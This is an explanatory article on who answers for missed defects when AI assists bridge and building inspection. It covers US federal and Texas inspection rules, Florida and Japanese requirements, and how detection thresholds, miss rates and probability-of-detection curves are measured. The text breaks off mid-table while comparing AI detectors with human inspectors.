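# Liability and oversight when AI inspects structures in place of engineers

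## Who inspects structures, who signs, and where AI comes in

Structural inspection is the periodic examination of bridges, buildings, railway track and other structures to find damage before it causes a failure. Steel rusts and cracks, concrete breaks away from the bars inside it, and rivers wash soil from under foundations. Governments therefore require owners to have many structures inspected at set intervals, and the rules usually link each result to a named, qualified person. Some owners and engineering firms now also use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly programs that learn from example data what defects look like or how structures tend to decay. Because the rules developed around human inspectors, it is less clear who is responsible for an unreported defect when a program does part of the inspection.

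Federal regulations spell out each step of highway bridge inspection in the United States. Congress ordered inspections in 1968, national standards followed in 1971, and since 1979 the standards have covered every bridge on a public road, according to Schoenecker and Januszkiewicz, two bridge engineers writing in the magazine *Civil Engineering* in 2025. Disasters shaped much of the detail. The failure of Connecticut's Mianus River Bridge in 1983 turned attention to fatigue and fracture, and the failure of New York's Schoharie Creek Bridge in 1987 led to mandates for underwater inspection. Railroads inspect their bridges under their own guidelines, within a management program that federal regulators require. The duty to inspect buildings comes mostly from state or city law.

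### A routine inspection, step by step

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), each state transportation department must ensure that every highway bridge in the state is inspected, except those owned by federal agencies or tribal governments. The state may delegate the work to a county or private firm but remains responsible for it. According to the physicist Alex Krasnok's *Quantum sensors could spot hidden damage in the thousands of US bridges* (2026), many bridges must be inspected at least every 24 months, with shorter intervals for riskier bridges and longer ones for some sound, lightly used bridges.

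Texas has about 56,000 bridges in the national inventory, and the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) does not employ enough people to inspect them. It hires engineering firms for much of the work, according to TxDOT's *Bridge Inspection Program Organization*.

A firm sends a team to inspect a bridge. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 650.305 Definitions* defines the team leader as the certified inspector on site who plans, performs and reports the inspection. *§ 650.313 Inspection procedures* requires the team leader to be at the bridge and take an active part throughout the inspection. The team leader need not be a licensed engineer. Someone with five years of bridge inspection experience can qualify by completing an approved training course and scoring at least 70 percent on its final test.

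The team looks over the deck (the surface that carries the traffic), the superstructure (the beams or trusses under it) and the substructure (the piers and abutments that support them). Inspectors tap concrete with a hammer and listen for the dull sound of a hollow patch. On bridges over water, they lower a weighted tape from the upstream side to measure the depth to the channel bed, since a deepening bed can mean that the river is undermining a pier. They take photographs from prescribed positions. Federal rules also require a hands-on inspection, done within arm's length, of any steel tension member whose failure alone could bring down part or all of the bridge.

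The inspectors then give each major component a condition rating from 0 to 9. On the scale in *Roads and Bridges*, from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, 9 is excellent, 5 is fair (sound, with minor cracks), 4 is poor, and 0 is out of service and beyond repair. The lowest rating among the primary components determines the rating of the whole bridge. Similarly, TxDOT's *Recording Condition Ratings* warns inspectors that weak bracing can lower a superstructure's rating to poor even when the main beams show no significant deterioration. One unreported defect in one member can therefore be the difference between a fair rating and a poor one for the whole bridge.

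In Texas the team leader signs the inspection report, and a professional engineer licensed in the state signs, dates and seals the cover page, the only page that needs a seal under TxDOT's *Inspection File Contents*. When the department's own inspectors are not engineers, the TxDOT engineer in charge of the district's bridges acts as engineer of record for their reports. The federal rule on who must be at the bridge does not cover this engineer. So long before AI, an engineer could properly seal findings based on what someone else saw.

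If damage may have weakened a bridge, a licensed engineer must calculate how much weight it can still carry, or directly supervise the calculation. If the bridge needs weight-limit signs, the owner must put them up within 30 days of that result. The owner must close the bridge if it cannot carry three tons.

Repairs follow a separate process. TxDOT sorts recommended repairs into four levels: action within 30 days, within 6 months, within 24 months, or with no set date. For the two most urgent levels, the inspector must phone the district office by the day after finding the problem. District staff review each recommended repair and assign it to a maintenance crew, a future contract, or, if a county or city owns the bridge, that owner. TxDOT's *Maintenance Module Process* requires photographs of the finished repair before the district closes the item.

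When a locally owned bridge should close, the inspector alerts the TxDOT district, the district confirms the condition, and the local government closes the road. The state can pressure the owner by warning of a possible loss of federal funds, according to TxDOT's *Procedures for Closing an Off-System Bridge*. The state also reports the most serious defects, which federal regulations call critical findings, to the Federal Highway Administration. If a finding fully or partly closes a bridge on the National Highway System, the state must report it within 24 hours.

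Someone other than the original author must review reports and calculations. Texas also sends reviewers to watch inspection teams on at least 2 percent of the bridges in a routine cycle. TxDOT's *QC Review Elements* states that these visits are meant to check staffing and procedure, not the accuracy of the ratings, so a reviewer could find everything in order even if the team overlooked a crack.

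### Finding, judging and repairing

At least three parties have separate jobs in keeping a structure safe, though after a failure people tend to ask why "the inspectors" let it happen. The inspector finds and records defects, the engineer judges what they mean for the structure and signs that judgment, and the owner decides on repairs and pays for them. If a beam has a growing crack, the inspector may overlook it, or the inspector may report it and the engineer may allow 24 months for action needed within 30 days, or both may do their work well and the owner may fail to act on the report. Any of these mistakes can lead to the same failure, but a different party makes each one.

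In a sign-off, a named person accepts responsibility for an inspection or other work. The engineer of record is the licensed engineer whose seal is on a document and who answers for its content. Before sealing it, that engineer must have had responsible charge, meaning direct control and personal supervision of the engineering work. How much checking this takes is a separate legal question. A state or provincial licensing board grants the license and can discipline its holder. In a negligence claim, a court measures the engineer against the standard of care, which is the skill and care that a reasonably competent professional would have used.

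AI is used first at the finding stage. Owners also use AI software at the next stage, to rank bridges by how soon they need money.

### How an AI inspection works

Developers first train a model on a large set of photographs in which people have marked defects such as cracks, rust and broken-away concrete. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output matches the human marks as closely as possible. A drone, a vehicle or a person with a camera then photographs the structure, and the model processes the new images. In a common design, it divides each image into regions and gives each region a score between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning a closer resemblance to the marked defects. The score doesn't measure how dangerous a defect is, which remains an engineering judgment about the structural member, its load and what else would hold if it broke.

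Someone has to choose the score above which the AI flags a region as a possible defect. This score is called the threshold. A flag where there is no defect is a false alarm. Saar Dickman, who runs the Israeli company Dynamic Infrastructure, told The Jerusalem Post that in its early days the company's system flagged a red-haired woman standing on a bridge in Greece as a patch of rust. A miss, or false negative, is a real defect that an inspection by a person or a machine does not report. The miss rate is the share of real defects that go unreported.

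Changing the detection threshold reduces either missed defects or false alarms but increases the other. The figures below are invented, for a survey that produces 10,000 image regions, 50 of which contain a real defect. The same pattern holds for any detector that makes mistakes.

| Threshold | Real defects flagged | Misses | Miss rate | False alarms | Flags to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 10 | 35 |
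| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 20% | 200 | 240 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 2 | 4% | 1,500 | 1,548 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the engineer has a short list of flags to check, most of them real defects, but half the defects are missing from it. At 0.2, the list includes nearly every defect, but 97 of every 100 flags are false, and the engineer must stay alert through all of them. A better model improves every row, while changing the threshold only moves the user from one row to another. The software vendor, the inspection firm or the owner may choose the threshold, and whoever does is deciding how many defects go unreported, even if the setting looks like a technical detail.

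A single miss rate also doesn't show how detection varies with defect size. Engineers therefore use the probability of detection, which is the chance that a given inspection method finds a defect of a given size. A method may catch nearly every wide crack but few hairline ones, and its overall miss rate will then depend on how many of each the test contained. Adjusting the threshold cannot reveal defects the camera never recorded. Corrosion can spread under a deck that looks sound, as Krasnok points out, and a small crack can sit inside a weld.

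### Three ways to use it

How much the AI's misses matter depends on how much of the inspection people still do. In the most cautious arrangement, the AI is a second reader. A team carries out the full inspection, the AI then analyzes the images, and the team rechecks anything the AI flagged that they had not reported. In another arrangement, the AI is a filter that processes all the images, and people look only at what it flags. In the third, the AI is a substitute for some inspections. For example, a team might visit every four years instead of every two, with a drone survey and AI analysis between visits.

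A little arithmetic separates them. Let *h* be the share of defects that the human team misses unaided, *d* the share that the AI flags, and *a* the share of genuine flags that the person checking them accepts as genuine. If the human and machine errors are independent, the share of defects that gets past a second-reader inspection is

*h* × (1 − *d* × *a*).

With *h* = 0.2, *d* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.9, which are again invented numbers, the result is 0.2 × 0.28, or 5.6 percent. When the same software is used as a filter, nobody looks at the unflagged images, which is equivalent to setting *h* to 1, and the result is 28 percent. Assuming independence somewhat overstates the benefit of a second reader, since the dirt or shadow that hides a crack from a person will often hide it from a camera too.

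The formula also shows how the cautious arrangement can become less reliable. Automation complacency is the tendency of people to check less carefully because a machine is also checking. If the team, knowing that the software will follow, starts to miss 40 percent of defects instead of 20, the combined miss rate doubles to 11.2 percent. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to not act because the machine has flagged nothing, as when an inspector drops a suspicion because no flag appeared. If these habits go far enough, software meant as a second reader becomes a filter in practice, though nobody chose to use it that way.

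The formula leaves out some of what is lost when a drone survey replaces a human visit. Nobody uses the hammer or the weighted tape, and an experienced team leader has no chance to notice anything on the way to the bridge. A defect that the drone survey misses may also keep growing until the next human visit, which could be up to four years after the last one instead of two.

### Why owners want it, and what they use in 2026

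The workload is large. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Bridges 2025 fact sheet* (2025) counts 623,218 bridges in the United States, with 44.1 percent in good condition, 49.1 percent in fair and 6.8 percent in poor. It puts the ten-year funding gap at $373 billion. Krasnok, citing ARTBA (2025), a trade association of road builders, puts the cost of all needed bridge repairs at $467 billion. Preserving a fair bridge usually costs less than restoring a poor one, so owners have reason to want damage found early and repairs put in the right order.

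Access is also a problem, because an inspector has to get close to a member to judge it. On a suspension bridge, that means working on tall towers and long cables. Elsewhere it may mean using ropes, platforms or trucks that disrupt traffic. Drones with high-resolution and thermal cameras can reach places that are dangerous for people. Schoenecker and Januszkiewicz, whose firm inspects bridges by rope, welcome the new tools but still consider the feel and sound of a hammer unparalleled.

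AI use in 2026 looks more modest than the phrase "AI inspection" suggests. The engineering consultancy HDR has a tool that learns from past inspection records to forecast how a bridge will deteriorate and compare repair plans within a budget. In HDR's *AI-Enhanced Bridge Management With Maryam Bostani*, the firm's head of AI for bridges says AI-assisted inspection with drone images has yet to be integrated. Dynamic Infrastructure told The Jerusalem Post that governments in 13 US states use its platform, which helps engineers review inspection data and decide which structures to prioritize. The company reported revenue of $1 million for 2025, an average of less than $80,000 a state, so these are probably small deployments.

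Civil engineers revise the platform's analysis at set points, and Dickman said that AI cannot yet fully replace them. The company, which has an interest in the liability question because it sells the software, holds that the owner is supposed to know what is in the information because a certified person collected it and the owner paid for it.

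## Checking which inspections the rules let AI do

The National Bridge Inspection Standards, the federal rules for highway bridges, contain no provision on AI. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) last rewrote them in 2022, partly to account for new technology such as drones. Anyone who wants to know what the standards allow an AI system to do has to infer it from the requirements for human inspectors and the agency's answers about drones.

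### What FHWA decided about drones

FHWA published its *National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2022) with answers to the more than 3,000 comments it had received on the draft. Seven commenters asked whether owners could use drones or structural monitoring. The agency replied that proven technologies may "supplement but not supplant" inspectors and their visual and physical methods. It reasoned that drones at the time could not tap concrete, and that they missed the sounds a bridge makes and the way members respond to traffic. If drone photographs show a worrying change, an inspector must examine the spot by touch.

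Another commenter wanted performance requirements for drone inspections, with tests of accuracy and image quality. FHWA did not adopt them. It regards a drone as a way to see places that are hard to reach, so an inspection with a drone must meet the same requirements as one without, including having a team leader on site throughout.

The draft rule had also suggested that FHWA might approve exceptions to traditional methods. The agency dropped this idea and wrote that it does not intend to approve any exceptions. Railroads, by contrast, can apply for waivers from the track inspection rules. An owner who wants to try an emerging technology should inspect with proven methods and may use the new tool alongside them. This is bad for companies selling AI inspection, because their customers still have to pay for the ordinary inspection.

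The phrase "supplement but not supplant" comes from FHWA's explanation of the regulation. FHWA repeated it in *Questions and Answers on the National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2023), which by its own notice lacks the force of law. The regulation is looser about equipment. The eCFR's *Inspection procedures*, the current online text of § 650.313, lets inspectors use the advanced technologies listed in the Bridge Inspector's Reference Manual, which FHWA has promised to update as tools develop. FHWA could therefore accept an AI tool as equipment without amending the regulation, but it could not remove the team leader that way, because the regulation itself requires one.

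### The main provisions

Software cannot be a team leader, because the role requires a certified individual. Each state must keep a registry of its team leaders' qualifications and any adverse actions against them. Even a licensed engineer needs six months of bridge inspection experience to qualify, and every team leader needs 18 hours of refresher training every five years. The rules are less clear about whether a trainee can gain experience by reviewing AI flags in an office. FHWA wants more than half of a candidate's experience to come from bridge safety inspections, and it leaves the assessment to the program manager, who runs the state's inspection program. One criterion is whether the experience taught the skills needed to lead an inspection, which seems to count against a candidate who has mostly looked at images.

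The requirement to be at the bridge has become stricter. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Inspection procedures* (2013) already required a team leader at the bridge at all times, and the 2022 rule added that the leader must actively participate. A leader who sits in a truck while a drone flies a programmed route probably does not meet that standard. AI can still save work after the visit. The eCFR's *Definitions* define the inspection date as the day the field portion ends, which implies that some of the work happens elsewhere. No provision requires the leader to stay at the bridge while a computer analyzes photographs. But if the software flags a suspicious spot two weeks later, someone has to go back and examine it by hand. Running the analysis on site would avoid the second trip.

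An AI survey that finds no damage does not let a bridge's owner wait longer between routine inspections. The usual maximum interval is 24 months, or 12 when a major component is in serious condition (rated 3 or less). A state can extend the interval to 48 months under a simplified method if the bridge meets set criteria, including condition ratings of at least 6, enough load capacity and no fatigue-prone steel details of certain types. None of the criteria concerns how closely the bridge is monitored between inspections. An AI survey can shorten the interval, however, if it leads inspectors to serious damage.

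A second, more rigorous method allows up to 72 months between inspections. A panel that includes two professional engineers assesses how likely each type of deterioration is and how bad the consequences would be, and FHWA must approve the process. Software that forecasts deterioration, like HDR's, could supply evidence to the panel, but the engineers would still make the judgment.

The hands-on rule is the hardest for a new tool to meet. It applies to nonredundant steel tension members, meaning those with no backup. FHWA explains that bridges with such members are at elevated risk of sudden collapse, so an inspector has to find fatigue cracks while they are still small. Most cracks start near the ends of welds, often on the inside of a box beam. The inspector must come within arm's length of the entire member, inside and out. A camera that records finer detail from ten meters than the eye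 does from half a meter would still not satisfy this rule, though its images could help the inspector decide where to look first.

Inspectors can avoid working within arm's length of a member in two ways, neither of which depends on AI. Where a box beam is too small to crawl into, FHWA advises them to use borescopes, mirrors or other remote devices if they fit. An owner can also show, by a nationally recognized method of analysis, that the bridge would survive the fracture of the member. The member then no longer counts as nonredundant, and the hands-on requirement no longer applies. So an owner who wants fewer hands-on inspections has more to gain from structural analysis than from better AI for detecting damage.

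AI can assist most freely with critical findings, the defects that need immediate action. Any type of inspection can produce one. States must define critical findings to include at least any full or partial closure, any nonredundant steel tension member rated 3 or less, and any immediate repair needed to keep a bridge open. They must report closures on the National Highway System, and steel members with those ratings, within 24 hours of discovery. They must also send a written report on every critical finding each month until it is resolved.

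An AI flag is not a critical finding, since it marks only a possible defect. But the regulation does not define "discovery". Suppose the software flags a fractured beam on Monday and nobody opens the file until Friday. The state could argue that it discovered the fracture on Friday, but that reading gives more time to states that review their flags slowly. It would be safer for states to set a deadline for a person to review the most serious flags.

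The rules require someone other than a report's author to review it. A second check by software does not meet this requirement, but it could help reviewers choose which reports to reopen.

### Inspections with looser requirements

The federal rule does not require a team leader for damage, special or service inspections. A damage inspection follows an event such as a truck strike, and a special inspection monitors a known or suspected problem. A service inspection is a quick check for major problems, done halfway through the routine inspection interval on bridges where that interval is longer than 48 months. Staff with general knowledge of bridge maintenance can do it from the ground, and they need to record only the date and any follow-up action.

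| Inspection type | Team leader required at the bridge? | What AI can do under the federal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Initial, routine or in-depth | Yes | Assist |
| Hands-on, for nonredundant steel tension members | Yes | Assist, but not stand in for arm's-length access |
| Underwater | Yes | Assist in reading sonar images, which FHWA accepts for the general survey only |
| Special, in place of an extra full inspection | Yes | Assist |
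| Other special, and damage | The state decides | Replace part of the work, if the state's qualification rules allow it |
| Service | The state decides | Replace much of the work, with a person in charge |

The last two rows are an interpretation, since FHWA has not ruled on AI in these inspections. It deliberately left the qualifications to the states, reasoning that they know best how they conduct this work. Having a maintenance worker fly a drone and AI analyze the pictures seems reasonable for a service inspection, because the bridges are in good condition and the check is not meant to be thorough.

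Underwater inspection shows how a new tool can take over part of a job. The federal definition of underwater inspection allows diving "or other appropriate techniques", and some bridge owners wanted to use sonar. A study of underwater imaging that FHWA published in 2018 recommended wider use of sonar, but found that sonar had not been shown to identify some smaller details that may matter in judging a bridge's condition. FHWA now accepts imaging for Level I, the general survey, and still requires a diver for Level II, the closer examination. Sonar is not AI, but FHWA could likewise test software that finds cracks, identify what it cannot do, and allow it for the rest of the work.

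### Federal and state activity since 2022

FHWA has not yet taken that step for AI. The 2023 answers, some of them updated in 2024, repeat the position on advanced technologies and drones. FHWA's *National Bridge Inspection Program (NBIP) Metrics* (April 2026), the manual its engineers use to check each state's compliance, has no metrics for AI or drones. If a state let software replace a required inspection, FHWA would probably judge it under the ordinary metrics for intervals and procedures. If FHWA found the state non-compliant, the state would have 45 days to correct the problem or submit a plan. Continued non-compliance with a metric brings a statutory penalty.

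The agency is promoting AI in other ways. A notice for FHWA's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Center of Excellence* (2026) invites members to help shape playbooks, "trusted models and datasets" and procurement resources. If this work produced a trusted model for bridge images, owners would have a better basis for choosing software, but the inspection rules would not change.

States have mostly started with research and bridge management. The Illinois Department of Transportation's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies for Data-Driven Bridge Management* (2026) is a research project due to run until May 2028. According to ASCE (2026), the engineering firm Parsons trained a model to locate the truss joints of the Bridge of the Gods, over the Columbia River, from drone photographs and 3D scans. Such work helps engineers build a model of the bridge and raises no difficulty under the inspection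 rules, because nobody is using it to decide whether the steel has cracked.

Congress has shown little sign of changing the framework. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS to H.R. 8870, BUILD America 250 Act* summarizes a proposed highway bill. Under the bill's section on inspection standards, FHWA would review state compliance every two years. The summary of that section does not mention AI.

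### Florida's buildings and Japan's bridges

Florida's rule for older condominium buildings is more specific about who inspects them than about how. The legislature passed it in 2022, after the collapse of Champlain Towers South in Surfside killed 98 people. Section 553.899 of the Florida Statutes generally requires condominium buildings of three or more stories to have a "milestone inspection" at 30 years and every ten years after that. In the first phase, a licensed architect or engineer examines the building visually and assesses its structural condition. If they find signs of substantial structural deterioration, a second phase follows, with whatever testing the inspector directs.

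The statute sets no distance for the visual examination, so an engineer could presumably use AI to sort drone photographs of a façade and then decide which balconies to visit. Surface cracks and sagging count as substantial structural deterioration only if the licensed professional determines that they are a sign of it, so a defect flagged by AI has no legal effect until that person has judged it. AI can assist in both phases of the inspection but cannot replace the architect or engineer, and the licensing rules further limit how much of the work that person may leave to it.

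After falling ceiling panels killed nine people in the Sasago road tunnel, Japan required its road authorities from 2014 to inspect bridges every five years. In principle, they must do this by close visual inspection, which means getting near enough to judge the state of a member with the naked eye. The transport ministry's 2019 guidelines relaxed this rule by allowing another method if the inspector judges that it gives enough information for a diagnosis equivalent to one from the inspector's own close visual inspection. The ministry also publishes a catalog of support technologies with data on their performance.

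The Japanese guidelines let a drone or an AI tool replace part of the close visual work, which FHWA does not allow for a hands-on inspection. The inspector is responsible for that decision and has to make it for each particular bridge. A catalog entry may show that a camera can measure cracks of a certain width in good light, but the inspector still has to judge whether the underside of a given beam was too dirty or too dark.

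### Prescribing a method or prescribing a result

The phrase "within arm's length" prescribes a method. A rule that prescribed a result might instead require an inspection to find, say, 90 percent of surface cracks longer than 10 millimeters, by any means the owner chose. The Japanese guidelines fall between the two, because they use close visual inspection as the standard other methods have to match.

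Method rules have the practical advantage that a regulator can use records to check whether a qualified leader was at the bridge and when. Results are much harder to check, because nobody knows how many cracks an inspection missed. FHWA's engineers visit some bridges in every state each year, but their samples are small. For metrics that use random sampling, the first round aims for a 15 percent margin of error at 80 percent confidence, which requires about 19 bridges in a large state. Suppose, using invented figures, that replacing people with software raised the share of bridges with a serious missed defect from 1 percent to 3 percent. A sample of 19 would contain at least one such bridge only 44 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent before the change, so even reviewers who spotted every such defect could easily miss the increase in a single review.

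A rule that specifies how to inspect a structure also protects against failures that nobody thought to test for. An inspector within reach of a weld may notice a loose bolt or a smell of gas, neither of which would be in a crack detector's training data.

A poor inspection can satisfy a method rule. An inspector who is tired or in a hurry can be within arm's length of a crack and miss it. Method rules also give owners no reason to look for damage outside the prescribed method. In 2022 FHWA dropped a draft requirement to assess parts of a bridge that are not visible, after commenters objected that non-visual methods were unnecessary, costly or unproven in some situations. Routine inspections therefore don't have to cover reinforcing bars buried in concrete, and an owner who used a tool to examine them would be collecting information that the rules don't require.

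The choice between a method rule and a result rule largely decides who will pay for a new tool. Under a method rule, the tool can save money on access equipment and lane closures, but the owner still pays for the inspectors, so even a very accurate detector may sell poorly. Nobody then has much reason to fund a careful trial, and without trials the tool never becomes "proven" in FHWA's sense. A result rule would reward accuracy, but someone would first have to measure it on realistic defects for each type of structure. Vendors would also be tempted to tune their software to the test. To be fair, human inspectors would have to take the same test, which might be uncomfortable.

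Federal law requires the standards to specify the method by which states carry out inspections, so FHWA would probably need an act of Congress to adopt a rule that specified only the result. Within that limit, the sonar decision looks like the better model. Requiring arm's-length inspection of steel members whose fracture could bring down a bridge is defensible until trials show that another method finds small cracks as reliably. The requirement is harder to defend for the general photographic survey of a sound concrete bridge, where a missed defect is less likely to be fatal.

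### Deciding whether an AI inspection satisfies a rule

An owner, engineer or regulator can work through the question in this order:

1. Identify the rule and the type of inspection that is due. The federal standards cover highway bridges on public roads, not railroad or pedestrian bridges, and a state may have stricter rules of its own.
2. Read the binding text and write down everything it fixes: the person, that person's location, the distance, the technique and the deadline.
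3. Name the person who will meet each requirement once the AI is in use. If the only answer to any of them is the software, the inspection fails.
4. Look for wording that admits an alternative, such as "other appropriate techniques", an equivalence clause or a power for the state to set qualifications. If there is none, carry out the required inspection in full and use the AI alongside it.
5. If there is such wording, find out who decides whether the alternative is good enough, and get that decision in writing, with the evidence for it, before the inspection is due.
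6. Decide who will look at the flags and how soon.

A county might want to send a team to a bridge every four years instead of every two, with a drone survey and AI analysis in between. If the bridge is in fair condition, rated 5, it does not qualify for a 48-month interval under the simplified method. A survey without a team leader does not count as the skipped two-year inspection, so the plan fails at step 3. If the bridge is rated 7 and meets the other criteria, the state may already allow 48 months, and the drone survey is an extra precaution that no federal rule requires.

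## Measuring how many defects the AI misses

Japan's guidelines allow another method if it is as good as close visual inspection, and FHWA wants "proven" technologies. In both cases someone has to show that the AI works. Testers run the detector on defects that they have already located and measured, or made themselves, and count how many it finds. They can't get this evidence from a bridge in service, because nobody knows which of its cracks went unreported.

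### Miss rate, false alarm rate and precision

Suppose a drone survey produces 10,000 image tiles, 50 of which contain a crack. The AI flags 95 percent of the cracked tiles and 2 percent of the sound ones. On average it flags 47.5 cracked tiles and misses 2.5, so its miss rate is 5 percent. Its false alarm rate, the share of sound tiles it flags, is 2 percent. Because there are 9,950 sound tiles, the engineer gets an average of 199 false alarms. Precision, the share of flags that mark a real defect, is 47.5 out of 246.5, or about 19 percent.

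Software companies often advertise accuracy, the share of all tiles that the AI classifies correctly. This detector's accuracy is 98 percent. A program that flagged nothing would miss every crack but still score 99.5 percent on the same survey.

In *Faithful but Not Plausible*, Samsami and Nassar trained three small models on photographs of concrete bridge decks. The models were 91 to 92 percent accurate but missed 35 to 44 percent of the cracked patches. The published figures imply that about 15 percent of the test patches were cracked, so a program that flagged nothing would have been about 85 percent accurate. Samsami and Nassar were studying how to explain a model's output and needed only competent models. They note that their thresholds favored precision over finding more cracks.

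Precision depends heavily on how common cracks are in the test. If 15 percent of tiles had cracks, the detector in the first example would have a precision of 89 percent instead of 19, with no change to the software. An owner who reads "89 percent precision" in a brochure and then surveys a sound bridge will get a much lower figure. Miss rate and false alarm rate vary less between surveys, provided that the cracks and surfaces are similar.

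Estimating the miss rate by checking a sample of the unflagged tiles takes a lot of work when few of them are cracked. If three are cracked, a reviewer would have to look at about 63 percent of the unflagged tiles to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one, which is most of the work the owner bought the AI to avoid.

### Probability of detection by crack size

An engineer planning inspections needs to know how long a crack is likely to get before an inspection finds it, because the next visit has to come before the crack grows from that length to a dangerous one. For this, testers collect cracks of many known lengths, record a hit or a miss for each, and fit a probability-of-detection (POD) curve:

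ln(POD / (1 − POD)) = b0 + b1 ln(a)

Here *a* is the crack length and POD / (1 − POD) is the odds of detection. The slope b1 sets how fast the odds rise with length, and b0 shifts the whole curve. Maximum likelihood fitting finds the values of b0 and b1 that make the observed hits and misses most probable.

To find the length that the detector catches 90 percent of the time, usually written a90, set POD to 0.9. The odds are then 9 to 1, and ln 9 is about 2.197, so

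a90 = exp((2.197 − b0) / b1).

At 50 percent the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so a50 = exp(−b0 / b1).

In 2023, Kompanets, Leonetti and colleagues published what they believed to be the first probability of detection curve for an AI crack detector on steel bridge images, in *Probability of detection curve for the automatic visual inspection of steel bridges*. They used 100 photographs of cracks whose lengths inspectors had marked, and 300 without cracks. On their curve, the detector has a 50 percent chance of catching a 33.2 mm crack (a50) and a 90 percent chance of catching a 182.8 mm crack (a90). These values imply a b0 of about −4.51 and a b1 of about 1.29, so the detector would catch a 100 mm crack about 80 percent of the time and a 10 mm crack about 18 percent of the time.

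A curve based on 100 cracks is uncertain, so testers also calculate a90/95, the length at which even the lower edge of the 95 percent confidence band reaches 90 percent detection. For this detector it was 427.9 mm. Inspection plans should use this figure, and few owners would be happy to rely on a method that might need a crack to be 43 centimeters long to have a 90 percent chance of detecting it.

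Those figures also depend on a generous definition of a hit. The software marks each pixel as crack or background, and the researchers counted an image as a hit if the software marked enough pixels as crack anywhere in it. An image could count as a hit because the software had marked a shadow beside the crack. When the researchers counted only pixels on the crack, a90 rose from 182.8 to 427.9 mm. The first definition would suit a tool that only picks out images for a person to examine, but a tool that points to the crack has to be judged by the second.

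### How many known defects a test needs

Suppose a detector finds each crack with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all *n* cracks in a test is *pⁿ*. A mediocre detector can manage a perfect score by luck, so testers ask how low *p* could be before a perfect score became implausible. By convention they draw the line at a 5 percent chance:

*pⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

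If a detector finds all 29 cracks in a test, the lower bound on its detection rate is 0.902, which supports the statement "at least 90 percent detected, with 95 percent confidence". Finding all 28 of 28 gives 0.899, just short of 90 percent, and finding all 10 of 10 supports only 74 percent.

| Detection rate to be shown, at 95% confidence | Cracks needed if the AI misses none | Cracks needed if it misses one |
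|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

The last column uses the same reasoning, but with the chance of at most one miss instead of the chance of none. All the cracks must be of the size and kind that the statement covers, because finding all 29 long cracks in a test is no evidence about short ones.

A test this small fails many good detectors. One with a true detection rate of 95 percent has only a 23 percent chance of finding all 29 cracks. A fairer test uses more cracks and sets the number of allowed misses beforehand. Repeated attempts make the test too easy to pass. A detector with a true rate of 90 percent has a 5 percent chance of a perfect score on one test, but if the vendor takes the test ten times, with fresh cracks each time, the chance of at least one perfect score is 38 percent. Owners should ask how many times the vendor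 took the test.

The arithmetic counts separate cracks, so a hundred photographs of one crack do not count as a hundred tests. The detector will probably find a wide, clean crack in nearly every picture, and will probably miss a crack hidden by old paint in every picture. Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, ran a model on 128 flaw images from one section of steel pipe with three cracks. The model missed all 128. If it had found them all, treating the images as independent would have supported a detection rate of at least 97.7 percent, but counting only the three cracks would have supported at least 37 percent.

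The number of independent tests usually lies between those extremes. If a test has *n* images, *m* of each crack, and the outcomes for the same crack have a correlation of ρ, the set is equivalent to roughly *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent tests. Ten cracks photographed 30 times each make 300 images. If the correlation were 0.5, a figure chosen for illustration, they would be equivalent to about 19 independent tests, too few to show even a 90 percent detection rate. Artificial copies of real cracks cause the same problem.

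Developers can make a related mistake when they divide their photographs into training and test sets. If they shuffle all the photographs and set aside a random fifth for testing, pictures of the same crack, or of the same girder on the same afternoon, may end up in both sets. The score then partly reflects how well the model recognizes things from its training data. It is safer to keep all photographs of some bridges out of the training data and test on those.

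### What human inspectors find

AI is best compared with the inspectors owners actually have, who are imperfect. The Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) was the first comprehensive study of how well inspections worked under the national program, which had begun 30 years earlier. Forty-nine inspectors from 25 states carried out ten tasks on seven test bridges. On average, the group gave each bridge component four or five different condition ratings. The researchers' model predicted that 95 percent of ratings would fall within two points of the average, a wide spread on a scale where one point separates fair from poor.

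In-depth inspections are meant to find defects such as weld cracks, but only 3.9 percent of weld inspections correctly identified crack indications, according to the Federal Highway Administration's summary of the study. On a concrete deck, only 6 of 22 teams estimated the share of the deck with delamination (separated layers) to within 5 percentage points of the true figure. The study is 25 years old, and training has changed since.

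The experiment in *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (Campbell, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) is more recent, and it is more useful for comparison with AI because it measured detection by crack length. The researchers built a mock bridge at Purdue University with its girders about 25 feet above the ground, and fitted it with steel specimens containing known cracks between half an inch and 5⅜ inches long (13 to 137 mm). Thirty inspectors from state agencies, private firms and federal bodies took part.

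Eleven of the inspectors first looked from the ground, as in a routine inspection, and found 4 percent of the cracks. Nobody could have found them all, because some were hidden behind the bottom flange. The same 11 then used a lift to inspect weathering steel, which forms a protective coat of rust. They found 11 percent of the cracks, and 6 of them found none. That figure probably understates what inspectors would find on a real bridge, because rust grew over the cracks while the specimens hung there, whereas traffic would keep working the cracks open. The researchers dropped both exercises after that.

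On painted steel the inspectors did better. Each of the 30 examined 147 specimens containing 70 cracks, taking just over four hours on average, and the best inspector found 60. The curve for these inspections has an a50 of about 26 mm. Later papers give different values for the a90. *Computer Vision and Augmented Reality for Human-Centered Fatigue Crack Inspection* (2024) gives 113 mm, and Kompanets and colleagues give 138.7 mm, slightly longer than the longest crack in the test. Either way, an arm's-length inspection that satisfies the federal rule can easily miss a crack as long as a finger.

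### How AI detectors compare

Kompanets and colleagues compared their detector with the Purdue inspectors and with a curve that the classification society DNV GL based only on expert judgment.

| Inspection of steel for cracks | Found half the time | Found 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Purdue inspectors, hands-on | 25.6 mm | 138.7 mm |
| DNV GL's expert estimate, moderate access | 37.4 mm | 369.7 mm |
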